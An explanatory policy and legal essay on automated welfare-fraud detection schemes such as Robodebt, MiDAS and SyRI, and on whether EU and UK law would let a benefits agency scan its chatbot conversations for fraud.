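Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year by comparing the earnings people had reported to the welfare agency with tax office records. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme therefore relied heavily on "income averaging", according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator.

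Averaging divides a year's income by 26 and assumes that the person earned that amount every fortnight. Suppose a student works for half the year at A$1,000 a fortnight, then stops work to study and claims a benefit of A$600 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. (These are simplified, invented rules.)

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
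|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit received | None | A$600 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$500 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged figure | No claim | A$425 |
| False overpayment | None | A$175 |

The student reported everything correctly but appears to owe 13 × A$175 = A$2,275. Averaging works for people with steady wages, which many claimants don't have. Peter Whiteford, an expert for the later public inquiry, made this point in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. He noted that averaging was especially likely to produce wrong results for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

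People could correct the figures, but they might have to find payslips from years earlier. If they didn't reply, the agency kept the average. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people who couldn't answer the letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress. The agency was supposed to exempt some vulnerable people or give them more help, but the markers identifying them in its files often lapsed.

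The scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, according to *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for the inquiry. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. Tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging in individual cases, but the agency kept using it for everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recounts that the agency stopped raising debts based only on averages in November 2019 and cut the existing ones to zero the following year. The commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", as quoted by Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

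Michigan made much the same mistake with unemployment insurance. Its MiDAS system looked for people who had claimed benefits in weeks when they were working, and could find them guilty of fraud without staff reviewing the case. Between late 2013 and mid-2015 it flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). People had to repay the benefits and pay heavy penalties, and FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported fines of tens of thousands of dollars on innocent people. The state audit covered in that article found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better.

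When the state reviewed cases that the MiDAS computer system had decided, 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, the Associated Press (2017) reported. A second review covered 28,000 cases, in which staff had apparently played some part. By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872 (47.5%), according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

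In 72% of those reversals, the agency had spread a quarter's wages evenly over its 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,000 in six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits would seem to have earned about $460 in every week of the claim. Staff helped if they handled these cases, but a reviewer needs something like a weekly breakdown of wages from the employer to avoid repeating the computer's mistake.

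Michigan stopped making automatic findings in August 2015. Bridge Michigan puts the number of people wrongly flagged at about 40,000.

### Scores that selected people

Someone accused of owing a debt under Robodebt could in principle disprove it with a payslip, but a risk score is harder to disprove because it measures only how closely someone resembles people who have caused trouble before.

The Dutch tax authorities used such a score to decide which childcare benefit claims to examine. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a self-learning model that scored applications for the risk of error, using nationality as one input. An official reviewed the high-scoring applications but received no explanation of the score. The model operated in a harsh political climate, which the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) traces partly to a 2013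 scandal over Bulgarians claiming Dutch benefits.

Much of the damage came after selection. When the government later decided which parents it had treated with bias, it used five criteria, which the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) lists:

- stopping the benefit without looking at the individual case
- asking for far too many documents
- carrying out a "zero tolerance" investigation
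- failing to ask again when something was missing
- refusing or cutting the benefit over the slightest irregularity

Parents could have to repay years of benefits because of a missing document. One mother, a student with three children under six, was billed over €100,000 and spent nine years dealing with the consequences, according to a Politico report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

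By the end of 2025, the state had recognised 43,753 victims and spent about €6.9 billion of the €11.3 billion budgeted for redress, according to the government's answers to parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Recognised parents receive at least €30,000, and about €40,400 on average. The quick first check rejected 14,805 parents whom a fuller assessment later recognised, about a third of all recognised victims. Courts set the recovery agency 17,937 deadlines for deciding cases, and it missed 14,083 of them.

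Compensation is still unfinished. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported in September that one foundation handling extra claims was completing about 300 a month and needed to complete at least 675 a month to meet the target of compensating everyone by the end of 2027.

The government also can't say exactly how many people it wronged. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation they weren't due. The dispute concerns parents whose benefit had stopped because they supposedly hadn't answered letters. Sandra Palmen, the minister responsible, rejected the report as incorrect and incomplete. She told parliament that the postal records show that a standard letter went out, but not whether or how the parent responded. Officials could settle the matter only by assessing everybody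 again, which she has refused to do. An agency that punishes people on the basis of a flag needs to keep enough evidence to undo the punishment later.

SyRI, another Dutch system, linked far more kinds of records, drawing on up to 17 categories of data that included work, tax, property, housing, education, pensions, debts and benefits. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how a foundation replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes, and a program then compared the linked records with a list of risk indicators. Each indicator carried points, and rarer ones carried more. If the points for a person, company or address passed a cut-off, the foundation restored the names and sent the file to government analysts, who decided whether to issue a "risk report".

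A risk report meant that someone was worth investigating. The ministry could keep it for two years. Agencies could not impose a penalty based on the report alone, but they did not have to tell the person it existed. The authorities announced five projects under the 2014 law, and the state confirmed in court that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts.

The judges accepted that the state should use new technology against fraud. They rejected the argument that it first had to prove SyRI effective, although the claimants said the projects had produced nothing. But the state wouldn't disclose the indicators, how it had validated them, or how the model combined them, because it said people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court therefore couldn't check the state's assurance that SyRI was a simple decision tree. Someone named in a risk report had no practical way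 to contest it, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the model was picking out poor people or immigrants. The analysts' review didn't solve this, because how they chose cases was also secret.

The court also objected to the amount of data. It found it hard to think of any personal data that SyRI couldn't use. Each agency judged whether its own records were necessary for a project, but no independent body assessed whether the combined intrusion was justified. For these reasons, the court held on 5 February 2020 that the SyRI rules breached the right to private life and had no binding effect.

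The judgment didn't rule out linking records. The state had cited earlier cases in which Dutch courts allowed agencies to compare records, but the judges said those cases were different because they involved limited data and objective criteria. The judges also left open whether other safeguards could make up for keeping a model secret. An independent inspector with full access might be one, though the judges didn't say what would be enough.

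### A careful attempt in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. Its Smart Check model was meant to help staff decide which welfare applications to investigate before the city paid anything. According to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city carried out a data protection assessment and a human rights assessment. Mark writes in *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* that the model scored applications on 15 criteria, none of them officially sensitive, and that its design let staff inspect how it produced the scores.

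The first version of Amsterdam's model wrongly flagged migrants and men too often. The developers changed how much weight it gave to different past cases, which reduced the bias in their tests. When the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications in 2023, it was biased in the other direction, against Dutch nationals and women. It also did no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Amsterdam abandoned it that September.

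Much of this is public because the city released several versions of the model, and data on its results, to MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. Their investigation, summarised by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, found that officials had followed recommended practice and still produced a system that was neither fair nor effective. The pilot suggests that an agency should test a model on live cases, without affecting anyone's payments, before trusting a correction that worked on old cases. One pilot in one city can't prove that a fair model is impossible.

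In 2026, the Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism went further and recommended that government stop data-driven profiling altogether. Delta's *Commission* reports that the commission pointed to checks on student grants, which had mainly targeted students from migrant backgrounds. In its report, *Principes voor profilering*, the commission acknowledges that profiling has no sharp boundary, which would make a ban hard to define.

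### Checks against a specific fact

The more successful schemes mostly run a narrower check, such as whether a pension is going to someone whom another register lists as dead. If so, one of the two records is probably wrong, and staff can find out which.

Britain's National Fraud Initiative has made comparisons like this since 1996. Councils, health bodies, pension funds and others submit records, usually every two years, and receive a list of mismatches to investigate. It might compare a council tax discount for people living alone with the electoral register, or a housing benefit claim with a public employer's payroll. Under the rules, a mismatch is a reason to investigate, not proof of fraud. For example, the electoral register may still list a son who moved out last year.

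The Cabinet Office credited the initiative with preventing or detecting about £443 million of fraud and error in the two years to March 2022. The savings are real, but much of the total is an estimate of future losses prevented, rather than money recovered. When a match shows that a pensioner has died, for example, the method has counted the annual pension for every year until the person would have turned 85. A pension of £6,000 a year still being paid to someone who died at 75 would count as £60,000, even if the family would have reported the death a month later.

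The US Treasury, which issues most federal payments, also checks them against lists of people who have died or are barred from receiving federal money. It reported preventing or recovering $31 million in a five-month trial with the full federal death records. In total, it reported preventing or recovering over $4 billion in the year to September 2024, up from about $650 million the year before. The Treasury attributed $2.5 billion of the 2024 total to identifying high-risk transactions and $1 billion to using machine learning to find cheque fraud faster.

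Most of the headline figure therefore came from risk scoring rather than exact matching. But these scores apply to payments rather than people. A bank, for example, can establish whether a cheque is forged without deciding whether its owner is honest. The Treasury's estimate of prevented losses is also less certain than its figure for recoveries, because an agency might have stopped some of the payments anyway.

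Even death records contain errors. The Social Security Administration processes about three million death reports a year and says that fewer than a third of 1% need correcting because the person is alive, which could still mean nearly 10,000 people a year. They can suddenly lose their income, but the error is clear and they can disprove it by appearing in person.

Britain's Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 extends this kind of check to bank accounts. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most British benefits, can require banks to look for accounts that receive certain benefits and show signs of ineligibility, such as savings above the £16,000 limit for Universal Credit. The bank reports the account details and the sign it found but must not share transactions. DWP staff must then investigate before deciding anything. An account over the limit may hold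 compensation that doesn't count towards it, or money the customer is looking after for a relative.

The government forecast that the Act as a whole would save £1.5 billion over five years. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, certified that figure before the powers came into use, so it isn't evidence that they work. The forecast saving is also small compared with the roughly £9.5 billion that the DWP estimates it overpaid through fraud and error in 2024–25 alone. The National Audit Office has qualified its opinion on the department's accounts for more than thirty years because of such overpayments. Checking every relevant account is a large intrusion to address a modest share of the problem, although banks hand over a much narrower range of information than SyRI used.

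A factual match can also go badly wrong if one of the records is incomplete. In 2025 the UK tax authority, HMRC, suspended child benefit for about 23,500 families because travel records suggested that they had left the country for good. Many had been on holiday, and their return was missing from the records. HMRC had stopped the payments before asking the families about their travel. It later went back to its usual practice of giving families a chance to respond before they lost any money. Checking before payment prevents people from building up debts, but suspending a payment already penalises a family living from week to week.

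### From records to conversations

The worst of these schemes had several harmful features at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the harm. The childcare system used nationality and gave its reviewers no reasons, and people then faced demands for large repayments over small mistakes. Monitoring a benefits assistant would share some of these faults and would mostly lack the best feature of the successful schemes.

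A conversation rarely contains a fact that an agency can check against other records. A claimant who asks about savings above £16,000 may not have that much. Their bank balance would show whether the claim is false, and the 2025 Act lets the DWP find that out without knowing that they asked. A flag from the chatbot would therefore help very little in detecting undeclared savings.

Monitoring chats would add more where no good record exists, for example on whether a partner lives in the home. The agency might be tempted to rely most on chat logs as evidence in these cases, where it has little other information to check them against. But someone who asks about a partner moving in may not be living with one.

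Robodebt's averaging ignored when people earned their money. Magnet, the detector that keeps a few bits per account, similarly doesn't record when someone obtained each item on its list, so paperwork for two house moves years apart can look like parts of a single plan. Storing a month with each bit would take very little space and let the agency tell the moves apart, but it would also reveal slightly more about the person.

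Even if a detector isn't given people's nationality, other details can reveal it. Amnesty International warns about proxies, which are apparently neutral details, such as a postcode, that correlate with a protected characteristic. A conversation can contain many proxies for nationality, including the language someone writes in, a question about a residence permit or a mention of money sent to relatives abroad. Smart Check's developers couldn't keep it balanced even with only 15 inputs to examine, and a language model that reads free text has no fixed list of inputs.

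An agency would also want to keep its list of suspicious patterns secret, for the reason the Dutch state gave in the SyRI case. That reason has some merit, since a fraudster who knew Magnet's list could get one of the items elsewhere. But the agency could still tell a flagged person which items it had counted, and let an outside inspector examine the full list and its error rates.

People must be able to respond when a system flags them, and failing to reply shouldn't count against them. Officials running Robodebt and the childcare authorities both treated a missing reply as grounds for taking money away, and many of the people who didn't reply were ill, overwhelmed or had never seen the letter. Someone asked to explain a question they typed into a chatbot eight months ago is even less likely to have a good answer, because people don't keep records of why they asked something.

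The least harmful use of a flag would be to move a claim up the queue for an ordinary check before payment. The person deciding the claim would see the application and supporting documents but not the flag, so suspicion from the chat couldn't influence the decision. If the documents were in order, the agency would pay on time and delete the flag. It should also check a random sample of claims in the same way. If the flagged claims were false no more often than the random ones, the agency would have no reason to keep reading the conversations.

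## What European and British law allows

A benefits agency in Europe may keep what people ask its assistant, link the records and search them for fraud, but the legal conditions become stricter at each step. No court seems to have decided a case about monitoring a government chatbot yet. The most similar rulings concern airline passengers, people who share films online and police databases, so applying them to a benefits assistant involves some guesswork.

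The main law is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Britain kept a copy, the UK GDPR, when it left the EU, and loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

Police work falls under a separate EU directive. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a judgment on airline passengers' data, the Court of Justice of the EU held that the directive applies instead of the GDPR only if the body using the data is an authority responsible for dealing with crime and is using the data for that purpose. The court added that this exception to the GDPR must be read strictly. A benefits agency that scans conversations to avoid paying wrong claims is therefore probably under the GDPR, even though some false claims are crimes. If the agency passes a case to prosecutors, the directive covers what the prosecutors do with it.

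### Keeping the conversations

Under the GDPR, an agency may keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and only for as long as it needs that data. The GDPR doesn't set a number of days, and the agency has to justify the retention period separately for each purpose. For example, letting people reread their old conversations justifies storing a conversation until the person deletes it, but doesn't justify keeping a deleted conversation for the fraud team.

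European courts ask whether an authority could achieve its aim about as well with less intrusion, so the detector tests described earlier are legally relevant. In both Magnet's test and Azarafrooz's, the detector that kept the most text didn't catch the most attacks. An agency that wanted to store full transcripts for abuse detection would have to explain why it needs them. It could correctly reply that neither test involved benefit fraud, but it would then have no evidence that transcripts work better.

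Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, religious belief, political opinion, ethnic origin, sexual orientation and a few other subjects. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, the Court of Justice held that this protection also covers details that reveal such things indirectly, such as a spouse's name that shows someone is gay. Conversations about benefits contain a lot of this kind of information. For example, asking about a disability benefit suggests that the person asking, or someone close to them, may be disabled.

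An agency can process such data under exceptions for social security or for a substantial public interest. Both exceptions require a basis in legislation with safeguards for the people concerned, so the agency can't decide for itself that fighting fraud is important enough.

The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) apply similar principles to language models. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and Britain is a member. A committee drafted the guidelines in May to explain the organisation's data protection treaty, and they aren't binding. They list prompts, uploaded documents and usage logs among the data that can reveal sensitive personal circumstances, and they call for particular caution in public administration. They also warn that harmless-looking details can reveal sensitive facts when a system combines them,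 as cross-session monitoring does.

### Linking them

Every use of personal data needs one of the legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. The obvious one for an agency is Article 6(1)(e), which covers processing necessary for a task in the public interest. Under Article 6(3), that task must have a basis in EU or national law, and the law must be proportionate to its aim.

Companies that monitor for abuse often rely on their "legitimate interests" as a legal basis, weighing them against their users' interests. Public authorities can't use this basis when they perform their tasks, because legislators are supposed to decide what the state may do with people's data. Consent wouldn't help much, since someone who needs benefits is in a poor position to refuse.

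Benefit laws usually require agencies to check claims, which is probably a good enough legal basis for comparing a claim with its supporting documents. It is a weaker basis for linking everything a claimant asked in the months before claiming, and weaker still for linking the questions of people who never claim. SyRI, the Dutch system that linked citizens' records, had detailed legislation behind it and a court still ruled against it, so an agency would be unwise to run a comparably broad system under only a general duty to prevent fraud.

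If the agency collected the conversations only to answer questions, using them to look for fraud is a change of purpose. This is where purpose limitation applies. Without consent or a law that permits the change, the agency has to show under Article 6(4) that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. It must consider:

- how closely the two purposes are connected
- the setting in which people provided the data
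- how sensitive the data are
- what the new use could mean for the people concerned
- safeguards such as encryption or codes in place of names

Searching conversations about benefits for fraud looks incompatible with their original purpose on most of these factors. People typed sensitive details to get help from an agency they depend on, and the new use could lead to an investigation. Replacing names with codes would help a little.

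The agency could avoid the test by naming fraud detection as a purpose from the start, but it would still need a legal basis, and the wording would have to be specific. A claimant who read "preventing misuse of this service" would probably think of hackers, and wouldn't realize that a question about a visiting partner might be used as evidence against her.

Replacing names with codes doesn't take the records outside the GDPR either. In September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about comments that the Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. The Board replaced their names with codes before passing the comments to a consultancy. Only the Board could link the codes back to the names, as datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains.

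The Court of Justice of the EU clarified what counts as personal data in EDPS v SRB, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The court held that opinions necessarily relate to the person who expressed them. It also held that coded data may or may not be personal data for a recipient, depending on whether the recipient can reasonably identify anyone. The case arose under the data protection rules for EU institutions, but the GDPR uses the same definitions, so Baker Botts expects the ruling to apply there too (*CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*).

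A benefits agency that holds both the codes and the logins is in the Board's position, so the records are personal data for the agency. An outside company that analysed coded conversations might not be handling personal data, but people type their names, addresses and employers into chat boxes, and a code on the account doesn't remove those details. According to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025), the judges also held that the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data. An agency that plans to send coded conversations to a fraud contractor should therefore tell people before they start typing.

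The EU's e-privacy directive also generally requires a website to get consent before it stores or reads information on someone's device, including through cookies or device fingerprinting, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person has requested. An agency would struggle to argue that tracking a browser for months is strictly necessary to answer a question about what counts as savings.

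### Scanning everyone

Both Magnet and the cross-account detectors read every conversation, including those of people nobody suspects. The closest precedent is a case about airline passengers. An EU directive requires airlines to send booking details, known as passenger name records, to a national unit that checks every traveller against databases and pre-set criteria. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the system, and in June 2022 the Court of Justice upheld the directive, but only by interpreting it to include strict limits.

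The Court noted that automated analysis had wrongly identified at least five in six of the people it picked out, according to *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Court considered this number of false matches substantial but did not think it made the system unsuitable, partly because staff had to review each match before acting on it.

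The ruling helps defenders of monitoring because it shows that a system can check everybody and be wrong about most of the people it flags without being illegal for that reason alone. But if 100 people in a million were abusive, Magnet's precision would be about 0.2%, roughly one-eightieth that of the system in the ruling. The judges set no minimum precision, so nobody knows whether they would accept one that low.

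The limits the EU Court of Justice set on the passenger name record (PNR) system are less helpful to a benefits agency. According to the EDPB's *Implementation of the PNR Directive in light of the CJEU judgment* (2025), states may use the system only against terrorism and serious crime with an objective link to air travel. The Court explicitly excluded ordinary crime, which would presumably include most benefit fraud.

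*Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* points out that the directive also forbids states to process passenger data that reveal health, religion, ethnic origin and other sensitive matters. If an agency removed such details from conversations about benefits, it would probably have little left to scan.

Some of the other limits would be easier to meet. The Court cut the normal retention period from five years to six months and required clear, objective criteria for reviewing matches, according to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*. Six months would be enough to catch the claimant in the running example, who spreads the questions over six weeks. The Court also barred self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human review. Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, described this as a ban on black-box machine learning in his press release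 *Court ruling on passenger data*. Magnet's list of components would satisfy part of this rule, because experts write it in advance. It is much less certain that a language model filling in the list would be transparent enough.

In case C-470/21, decided in April 2024, the Court of Justice was less strict about records that reveal less about people. A French authority, then called Hadopi, was using internet providers' records to identify people whose IP addresses had been used to share copyrighted works, so that it could warn them. The court held that a state may require providers to keep everybody's IP addresses, even to fight ordinary crime, if they are stored in a way that prevents anyone from drawing precise conclusions about people's private lives. Providers must therefore keep IP addresses, names and other traffic data in genuinely separate stores, and an independent body must regularly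 check the separation.

The judges also recognised that repeated linking can reveal more than any one match. The French authority needed no prior approval to link a name to a shared work for the first two warnings. Before it linked them a third time, a court or independent body had to review the request if the combined information could reveal details of the person's private life. A film's title might suggest someone's politics or sexuality, and ten questions to a benefits assistant would usually reveal much more.

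The German Federal Constitutional Court went further in February 2023, when it found police data analysis laws in Hesse and Hamburg unconstitutional. Hesse's police were using a platform from the American company Palantir that combined records from separate databases. The judges held that such analysis is a new intrusion, even if the police collected each record lawfully, because it can produce knowledge that no single record contains. How serious the intrusion is depends on the data and the method. If a law places few limits on either, the police need concrete signs of a danger to something especially important, such as a person's life. A legislature can allow analysis on weaker grounds if it restricts the data and methods enough.

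This ruling binds German authorities and is only persuasive elsewhere. But its reasoning fits cross-session monitoring closely, because the purpose of comparing sessions is to learn something that no single session shows. In 2018, the same court held that scanning a number plate intrudes on the driver's rights even if there is no match and the system deletes the plate at once. By analogy, Magnet would intrude on the rights of everyone whose conversation it read, however few bits it kept.

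### Acting on a flag

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Stopping a benefit because of a flag would clearly have such an effect, and locking someone out of an online claim probably would too, even if the agency called it a security measure. Refusing to answer one question about savings probably wouldn't, if the person can read the rules elsewhere. An agency may make decisions restricted by Article 22 if a law authorises them and protects people's rights.

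Having a member of staff review a flag before the decision doesn't necessarily avoid Article 22. In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The judges held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, if fraud staff nearly always uphold Magnet's flags, the flag itself is likely to count as the decision in law.

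Staff must therefore be able to disagree with a flag, which is hard if the agency has kept only Magnet's bits. The agency could avoid most of this difficulty by using the flag only to decide which claims to check first.

People also have a right to an understandable explanation of how an automated decision used their data, as the Court of Justice held in a 2025 case about an Austrian credit check. A company that wants to keep its method secret must show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose. An agency that wants to hide its fraud indicators might have to do something similar.

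Before monitoring starts, the agency needs a data protection impact assessment that describes the system, its risks and how the agency will reduce them. The GDPR requires one for large-scale processing of sensitive data, among other things. If serious risks remain, the agency must consult the data protection authority before it starts monitoring. A useful assessment would include the expected number of false flags as well as the detector's test score.

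The Council of Europe committee insists in its draft that an assessment doesn't make a system lawful. The assessment may show that the agency should drop part of the plan or not start at all. The committee also rejects assessing a system only once, before launch. For a monitor, this would mean repeating the assessment when fraud staff add a new attack to Magnet's list or change the threshold.

### What is different in Britain

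Most of the 2025 Act's data protection changes took effect in February 2026. They make some steps easier for an agency, but not as much as it might seem.

| Step | EU GDPR | UK GDPR after the 2025 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A public task set out in law | The same, but the task must be the organisation's own |
| Reusing data to detect crime | Needs consent, a specific law or a compatibility test | Counts as compatible if it is necessary for detecting or preventing crime |
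| Fully automated decisions | Restricted, with a few exceptions | Generally allowed with safeguards, but still restricted if they use sensitive data |
| Cookies without consent | Only if strictly necessary for the service | The same, but preventing fraud in connection with the service counts as necessary |
| Court of Justice rulings since 2021 | Binding | British courts may consider them but don't have to follow them |

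The change on reuse matters most, because a British agency that collected conversations to answer questions could search them for signs of fraud without working through the five factors. The search would still have to be necessary and have its own legal basis. The Act also created a new legal basis that lets companies process data to prevent crime without the usual balancing exercise, but public authorities can't use it for their tasks.

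The requirement that the task be the organisation's own could be a problem for GOV.UK Chat, because GDS runs it while the DWP investigates benefit fraud. If GDS passed conversations to the DWP, both would need a legal basis. The Digital Economy Act 2017 might provide one, since it already lets listed public bodies share information to combat fraud against the state. But the law under which banks check accounts for the DWP specifies what the banks may look for and hand over. A similar law for conversations would be much safer than a broad reading of a general power.

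British ministries can also move more easily from the GDPR to the police rules, because the Data Protection Act 2018 lists government departments as authorities that can process data for law enforcement. A department that ran a monitor specifically to find crimes could use those rules. They still require any processing of sensitive data to be strictly necessary, and they would be poorly suited to a service that people mostly use for routine questions, such as when their pension will arrive.

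The looser rule on automated decisions may not help agencies much with benefits decisions. It generally doesn't apply when a significant decision relies on sensitive data, and a system that reads conversations about illness and disability would often be using such data. To use the looser rule, an agency would have to show that the health information didn't affect the result, which is hard to do with a language model.

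Britain is still bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A British court could find a monitor disproportionate under the Convention, as the Dutch court did with SyRI, even if it ignored the passenger ruling.

### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. A system is high-risk if public authorities intend to use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits. A monitor that helped decide claims would probably qualify. One that only blocked suspicious requests to the assistant might not, and one that ranked claims for checking would fall between these two cases. The requirements for high-risk systems include record-keeping and human oversight.

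The National Law Review reports that the EU postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Commission has also published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. If an agency launches a monitor now, it has a year before it must meet these duties, although the GDPR already requires many similar precautions.

One of the Act's prohibitions, in force since February 2025, could apply to a badly designed monitor. It bans using AI to predict, solely from a profile of someone or their personality, whether they will commit a crime. Systems that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity are exempt. Magnet's tally records what the assistant gave the person, which is a better basis than a guess about their character. But before anyone has made a false claim, there may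 be no criminal activity for those facts to be linked to, so an agency that investigated people based on the tally alone would risk breaking the law.

The change in dates came from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has been in force since July. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The bans take effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The regulation's preamble mentions abuse detection as one safeguard a provider could use to prevent such material, and says that any tracking of misuse must fully comply with privacy law. These provisions do not permit a benefits agency to monitor text conversations for fraud.

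The regulation also widens the conditions under which organisations, including those using an AI system someone else built, may process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The preamble gives the example of risk-scoring tools that can keep certain groups from public services. An agency could use this provision to check whether its detector flagged disabled people more often, if it had no other way to find out and met strict safeguards.

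The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR itself in November 2025, but they have not yet been adopted. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the negotiating position that member states agreed on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that talks can't begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

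The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, which might have taken some coded conversations outside the law. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states rejected this and would instead add an article on when a person counts as identifiable. They would also let websites use cookies without consent to keep a user's device secure, which is different from monitoring the user for fraud. An early Council draft dropped a planned rewrite of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

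The most disputed proposal concerns the use of personal data in AI. noyb's *AI* (2026), a response from an Austrian privacy campaign group, argues that the member states' text would presume companies have an overriding legitimate interest whenever they process data "in the context of AI". Even if noyb is right, an agency would gain little, because public authorities can't rely on legitimate interests for their tasks. A company supplying the model might benefit if it kept conversations for its own purposes, so the agency's contract would need to forbid keeping them for those purposes.

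### An account-level detector on the benefits assistant

Suppose an agency in an EU country offers an assistant that explains benefits and helps people with verified logins complete their claims. The agency runs Magnet, keeps only the merged bits and clears them after six months. If someone makes a claim after being flagged, the agency checks the claim sooner than it otherwise would.

A lawyer defending this system could argue that it keeps almost as little data as possible. The agency must know who its claimants are, and the law already requires it to check their claims. The flag doesn't delay anyone's money, and a person decides each claim based on its documents. The agency can also tell a flagged person which components it counted. On this view, Magnet is much milder than the passenger system that the Court of Justice upheld, because that system can lead to someone being stopped at an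 airport.

The argument against scanning conversations is that the agency doesn't need to read them. It can check a rent claim against the tenancy agreement, the landlord and the bank account without knowing what the claimant asked in March. If ordinary checks find the fraud about as well, scanning everyone's questions isn't necessary, no matter how little the agency keeps. Magnet's low precision further weakens the case for scanning. The passenger system also dealt with terrorism and serious crime, which are graver than a false rent claim.

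The second argument is stronger when the assistant only gives information. The agency could weaken it by running a trial and showing that flagged claims are false much more often than randomly chosen ones, but the trial would also need a legal basis. In Germany, it would be reckless to start without a law that specifies which data the monitor may use and how.

The case for monitoring accounts is much stronger when the abuse is probing for other people's records. The GDPR requires agencies to protect the data they hold from unauthorised access, so an agency has a legal duty to notice when one account looks up 300 strangers. Counting each account's lookups is enough for this. An agency could probably keep such a count in any EU country or in Britain, if it told users and gave professional advisers a way to explain their high numbers.

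### A cross-account detector on the same assistant

Now suppose the agency worries about a ring that uses a different stolen identity for each piece of its work. It runs the online stateful monitor Brown and colleagues built, which groups similar conversations from all users and judges each group. The agency keeps clipped text from everyone's conversations for six months and automatically refuses requests that complete a suspicious pattern.

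The agency's best argument is that no milder measure will work, because Magnet checks accounts one at a time and each looks harmless on its own. The people whose identities the ring has stolen also deserve protection. The monitor doesn't need names, so the agency could follow the French case and store the text separately from logins and IP addresses. Staff would link the two only for a flagged group, and only after an independent body had approved it. If a separate unit handled the text and had no reasonable way of identifying the writers, the 2025 ruling on coded data might mean that the unit wasn't handling personal data.

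But in the French case, the Court of Justice accepted broad retention because IP addresses, properly separated, reveal little about a person's private life. Here the agency would keep the content itself, and separating it from a name doesn't make "my husband hit me, can I still claim housing benefit?" any less private. In the first Schrems case, in 2015, the judges held that giving authorities generalised access to the content of electronic communications violates the essence of the right to private life. The comparison isn't exact, because people send these messages to the agency itself, but they don't send them so that it can compare them with a million strangers' questions.

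The Council of Europe's committee also considers removing names insufficient. It warns that inferring users' intentions threatens autonomy and private life even when nobody is directly re-identified. The passage is mainly about commercial systems that predict what people will buy, but the monitor would also infer intentions.

The evidence on effectiveness also weakens the agency's case. No policy that Sun and colleagues tested could stop attackers with unlinkable identities without blocking too many innocent requests. Courts will tolerate some errors in a system that works, but an intrusion is hard to justify as necessary if it probably won't catch the people it targets. The agency would also struggle to explain its automatic refusals, because they depend on other people's conversations.

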